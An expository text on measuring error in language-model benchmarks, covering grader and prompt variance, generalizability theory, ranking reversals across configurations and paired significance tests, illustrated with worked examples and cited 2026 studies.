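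## Estimating the total error and comparing models

Changing the prompt, the grader or the inference framework can move a score by several points, but the confidence interval in a typical benchmark paper takes no account of this. It usually comes from one formula:

95 per cent confidence interval = score ± 1.96 × s / √N

Here N is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item scores. For a model that gets 70 per cent of 400 items right, the interval runs from 65.5 to 74.5 per cent. It estimates how much the score might change with 400 different items of the same kind. It cannot include the effect of a different prompt, because the tester used only one prompt.

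*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, is unusually explicit that its intervals account for the choice of its 225 short scenarios but not for variation between prompts.

A tester who treats ten answers to one question as ten separate questions can underestimate even the part of the error that comes from items. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation groups such answers properly.

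### Why more items do not help

Suppose a benchmark's only grader is unusually strict and gives a model 66 per cent, while graders on average would give it 70. With 400 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 71 per cent, so it contains 70. With 10,000 items, it runs from about 65 to 67 per cent and excludes 70. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't correct for the grader's strictness.

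In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated this problem with testers who each picked one prompt, one grader and one temperature at random and calculated the usual interval. The interval contained the true average 45 per cent of the time with 20 items and only 5 per cent with 2,000. Messing had set the effects of prompts, graders and temperatures to similar sizes, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how often real intervals fail.

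Repeating a run reduces random error but not the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader model scored the same 20 responses twice and its scores did not change. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, but a consistently bad grader would have got the same result.

Some repeated requests do not produce new responses. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent each grading request three times and found that the service passing on the requests had at first returned stored copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats.

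A tester therefore has to vary a systematic choice or justify it. To vary it, the tester uses several prompts or graders and measures how much the score changes. A single choice is justified if it matches the intended use.

Averaging over several graders makes sense only if they roughly agree on what they are judging. When Messing had three models compare pairs of responses on political topics, depending on the settings, one picked the first response in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, another in 22 to 34 per cent, and the third in 55 to 71 per cent. Reporting the average of 34 per cent with a wide interval would hide a fault in the grading that needs fixing.

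### Splitting the error into parts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, is a method for calculating the error from several sources at once. It treats each mark as a sum of effects, such as how easy the item is and how strict the grader is. The variance of each effect is called a variance component. Some effects are interactions, such as when a grader is strict only about children's doses.

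The tester first runs a generalizability study, a pilot in which every grader marks answers to every item, and uses the marks to estimate the components. In a decision study, the tester then uses the components to calculate the error of untried designs. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the pilot needs repeated answers to each item. With only one answer per item, the tester can't distinguish a model's particular weakness on that item from an unlucky answer.

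Suppose the pharmacy benchmark has N items and K sampled answers to each, and every one of G graders marks every answer. The variance of the average score is then:

V(item) / N + V(grader) / G + V(item × grader) / (N × G) + V(answer) / (N × K)

The item and answer terms are the same as in the formula for repeated sampling, and the other two are new. The table compares two designs for a model that scores about 70 per cent. Both use 400 items and 1,200 marks, so the grading costs the same. Variances are in squared percentage points.

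| Source of error | Variance of one mark | Three answers, one grader | One answer, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 1,200 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Strictness of the grader | 16 | 16.00 | 5.33 |
| Grader's reaction to particular items | 300 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Differences between sampled answers | 600 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Total variance | 2,116 | 20.25 | 10.08 |
| Standard error (points) | 46 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

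Grader strictness contributes less than 1 per cent of the variance of one mark but 79 per cent of the variance of the average score when there is only one grader, because the formula divides strictness by 1 and the other components by at least 400. Spending the same money on three graders instead of three answers cuts the standard error from 4.5 to 3.2 points. The usual formula leaves out strictness, so it would give only 2.1 points for the design with one grader. The standard error of that design would not fall below 4 points even with unlimited items.

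In practice, the error components have to be estimated, and a pilot with few graders or prompts gives only rough estimates. Messing warns that with only three prompts, a 95 per cent interval may contain the true value 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

### Errors that affect a ranking

A grader's general strictness matters if a hospital requires a model to score at least 70 per cent, but it cancels out in a comparison of two models marked by the same grader. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes absolute error, which affects the score itself, from relative error, which affects comparisons. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates both for ratings of patients. Its relative error includes only effects that differ from patient to patient, while its absolute error also includes those that shift every patient's rating equally.

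When a grader compares models, the remaining problem is the grader's tendency, if any, to favour one model over another. Suppose this interaction between model and grader has a variance of 4 squared points. With one grader, the difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of at least √(2 × 4), or 2.8 points, regardless of the number of items. With three graders, the minimum is 1.6 points.

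Anand measured this interaction with 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) and nine grader models. The results use the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that comes from real differences between models:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(relative error))

Testers often aim for 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Anand estimated that a test with one grader could reach only 0.600, even with unlimited items. That estimate was based on nine graders, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current models as graders, the limit was 0.798. The size of the error therefore depends on which graders a tester might reasonably have used.

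The grading method had a larger effect. When graders compared two answers side by side, in both orders, the limit rose to 0.986 and a single grader was enough. But side-by-side grading has its own bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Human annotators can cause the same problem. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that models had chosen for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1 per cent of the total variation and differences between models for 0.7 per cent. Gemma-3-27B ranked first overall, but dropping one annotator put Claude-3-Haiku first, and dropping another put Mistral-Large first. Reaching a G of 0.8 on the 290 items would take 27 annotators.

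### Total error in a safety benchmark and MMLU

Messing applied this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three grader models judged whether each of 141 responses was safe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, which gave about 50,000 judgements. Disagreement between graders about particular responses was the largest source of variance, at about 44 per cent.

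Messing then calculated how other designs would change the variance of the average score. Doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 39 per cent, while adding five more repeats would cut it by less than 0.1 per cent. Using only one grader would slightly more than double it.

Another version of the paper is easy to confuse with this one because it also reports a figure of about 44 per cent. That version divides up the variance of the average score, not of a single judgement, and attributes 43.8 per cent of it to the graders' general strictness. Disagreement about particular responses accounts for only 16.7 per cent because it partly averages out over the items.

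Using stronger graders did not lower the share of variance due to disagreement about particular responses. On 24 of the safety items, this share was 23.8 per cent among the original three graders and 60.6 per cent among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The original graders' share was much lower on these 24 items than on all 141, so it depends on which items are chosen.

Messing also tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice test that needs no grader. The design again had five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats, which gives 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. On average, the usual standard error was 57 per cent smaller than the one that included all the measured sources.

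Prompts explain most of this gap, even though they contributed only about 2 per cent of the variance of a single answer (excluding interactions between prompts and questions). Averaging over 200 questions divides the variance from questions by 200, but using one prompt leaves the variance from prompts unreduced. Messing's variance components imply a standard error of about 2.4 points without the prompt effects and 5.9 points with them.

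The table shows how often 95 per cent intervals from single combinations contained the average over the full design. For MMLU, that average was each model's own.

| Task | Usual standard error too small by (%) | Usual intervals containing the average (%) | Full intervals containing the average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 93 | 93 |
| Safety judgements | 43 | 80 | 93 |
| Political ratings from 1 to 5 | 41 | 49 | 93 |

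MMLU has the largest underestimate, yet its usual intervals did as well as the full ones. Messing explains that prompts had little effect on two of the three models, so the wider intervals were mostly unnecessary for them. The test was also easy to pass, because the average came from the same items as the intervals and neither kind of interval was checked against scores on new items.

The components can also help a tester decide how to allocate a fixed number of model calls. Messing compared three allocations on MMLU. One, based on a 30-question pilot, added questions until all 200 were in use and then added prompts. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. When more calls were available, the plan also had about half the error of asking each question once with a single prompt. This second advantage depends on running out of questions, so it would probably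 be smaller with a larger pool.

### Limits of the error estimates

These calculations include only the factors that the tester varied. Messing did not vary the inference framework or the extraction rule. A language model wrote most of the prompt variants as close paraphrases, so the estimates of prompt effects are probably too low. The method also does not detect a bias that all the graders share or a kind of task that the benchmark leaves out.

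The sizes of the components also depend on the statistical model. Messing used a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, which treats a rise from 50 to 55 per cent as equal to a rise from 94 to 99 per cent. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for such outcomes, the second rise is about nine times as large.

This matters for AILuminate because the graders called about 94 per cent of the responses safe. When Messing repeated the analysis on the log-odds scale, the share from graders disagreeing about particular responses rose from 44 to 87 per cent. It was the largest component in both analyses. Neither percentage necessarily applies to a benchmark on which half the responses are unsafe.

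### How often the ranking reverses

Someone choosing a model may care less about variance than about whether another reasonable configuration would change the winner. For *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues measured this by counting configurations:

reversal rate = min(N₊, N₋) / C

C is the number of configurations, N₊ is the number in which model A scores higher, and N₋ is the number in which model B does. If A leads in 8 of 12 configurations, B leads in 3 and they tie in 1, the reversal rate is 3/12, or 0.25. A rate of 0 means the order of the two models never reverses, and the maximum is 0.5.

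Li and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. They combined four prompts, three decoding settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. Not every combination was possible, so most benchmarks had 48 configurations. The table gives the highest reversal rate among the three pairs of models and the number of different rankings that occurred.

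| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest reversal rate | Rankings reached (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, all six orders of the three models occurred, so a tester could have produced any ranking by choosing the configuration. Five of the six orders still occurred without the configurations that sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

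Some reversals come from mixing two kinds of measurement. On TruthfulQA, the ranking was the same in all 12 configurations that compared option probabilities. In the 36 that scored generated text, the highest reversal rate was 0.361. Mixing the two raised it to 0.479.

The reversal rate also ignores the size of each lead. Two equally good models could swap places in nearly half the configurations through random error alone, with leads of a point or less. A high rate might mean that the configuration matters a great deal or that the models are nearly tied. A tester should report the leads alongside the reversal rate.

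The study covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits, and one set of about 295 items per benchmark. Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand from common practice. The grid shows that reversals are possible within fairly ordinary settings, but because of these limits, the rate of 0.479 is not an estimate of how often real evaluations would favour the other model.

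### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B answer the same 300 pharmacy questions in one configuration:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 170 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 65 |

A scores 70 per cent and B scores 65, so A leads by 5 points. Only the 65 questions on which exactly one model is right give any information about which is better. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The tester can therefore calculate:

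z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86

Chance alone would produce a z at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. This z is just below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which corresponds to 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.2 to 10.2 points, so A could be much better than B or no better at all.

This is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative version that subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing. Here it gives 1.74, which corresponds to a p-value of about 8 per cent.

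Pairing the answers makes the comparison more sensitive without requiring more data, so *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the lead would be 3.8 points instead of 2.7, and z would be only 1.3.

Small leads are often not statistically significant. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1 per cent and Gemini Flash 18.4. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6 per cent, was clearly significant.

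Comparing many models requires a stricter threshold. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, a 5 per cent threshold would produce 0.75 false winners on average. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent by 15, which raises the required z to about 2.9. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and recommends accounting for both the number of comparisons and the pairing of answers to the same question. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual thresholds are also too lenient when researchers can choose how to run the evaluation.

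### Testing whether the lead survives

The z of 1.86 applies to only one configuration. Suppose the tester repeats the 300 questions with a more detailed prompt, and A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 33. B now leads by 1 point, with a z of −0.4. The lead has moved by 6 points, and the tester needs to know whether the prompt or chance caused the change.

The answers to individual questions help here too. Give A an advantage of 1 on a question that only A gets right, −1 on a question that only B gets right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detailed prompt lowers this advantage by 1 on 45 questions and raises it by 1 on 27. Then:

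z = (45 − 27) / √(45 + 27) = 2.1

The prompt therefore probably affects the two models differently. The tester should report both results without saying which model is better. Two prompts are enough to show that a lead depends on the prompt, but too few to estimate how much it would vary across all reasonable prompts.

If A had led by 5 points with both prompts, that would have suggested its lead did not depend on the prompt. But the two results would not have been independent, because both used the same 300 questions, which might happen to suit A.

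### One standard configuration or several

The main argument for a single standard configuration is that it makes scores comparable between laboratories and over time. It also prevents testers from picking the settings that favour their preferred model. Running one configuration is cheaper, which leaves more money for new items. Effects that shift all models equally also cancel out in a ranking. A range of results across configurations can mislead, because it grows as the tester adds configurations, and one absurd setting, such as a limit of five tokens, can make it too wide to mean anything.

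Comparing models under identical settings is not necessarily fair, since a prompt that works for one model can produce empty responses from another. Developers can also tune their models to a known configuration. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who submitted ten variants of a model and reported only the best result inflated the score by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Using several configurations reduced this inflation by up to 46 per cent.

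A single configuration can also misrepresent the differences between models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a report on six leading models, gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. With multiple-choice questions, five of the models averaged 83 per cent safe answers and differed by up to 8.4 points. With the same questions in open-ended form, they averaged 99.2 per cent and differed by less than 2.5 points. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores might reject a model over a difference that mostly disappears with open-ended questions.

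An average over models can hide such effects. In the same report, splitting each task into parts for separate model calls slightly improved the average score for not flattering users, but it lowered Claude Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A reasonable compromise is to choose one main configuration and a few alternatives that people would plausibly use before seeing any results, then report model A's lead over model B in each. A hospital that has already settled on a configuration should give the most weight to the result for that configuration. For a general claim that A is better than B, A should stay ahead in the alternatives too.

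A pilot can help to choose the alternatives. To find the largest source of error, Messing suggests using at least 30 items, two prompts and three repeats, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Somewhat larger pilots, with three prompts, five repeats and several graders and temperatures, correctly identified the largest source in both of Messing's tests on political responses. They were less reliable for estimating its exact effects, and one underestimated the variance of the average score by about a quarter.
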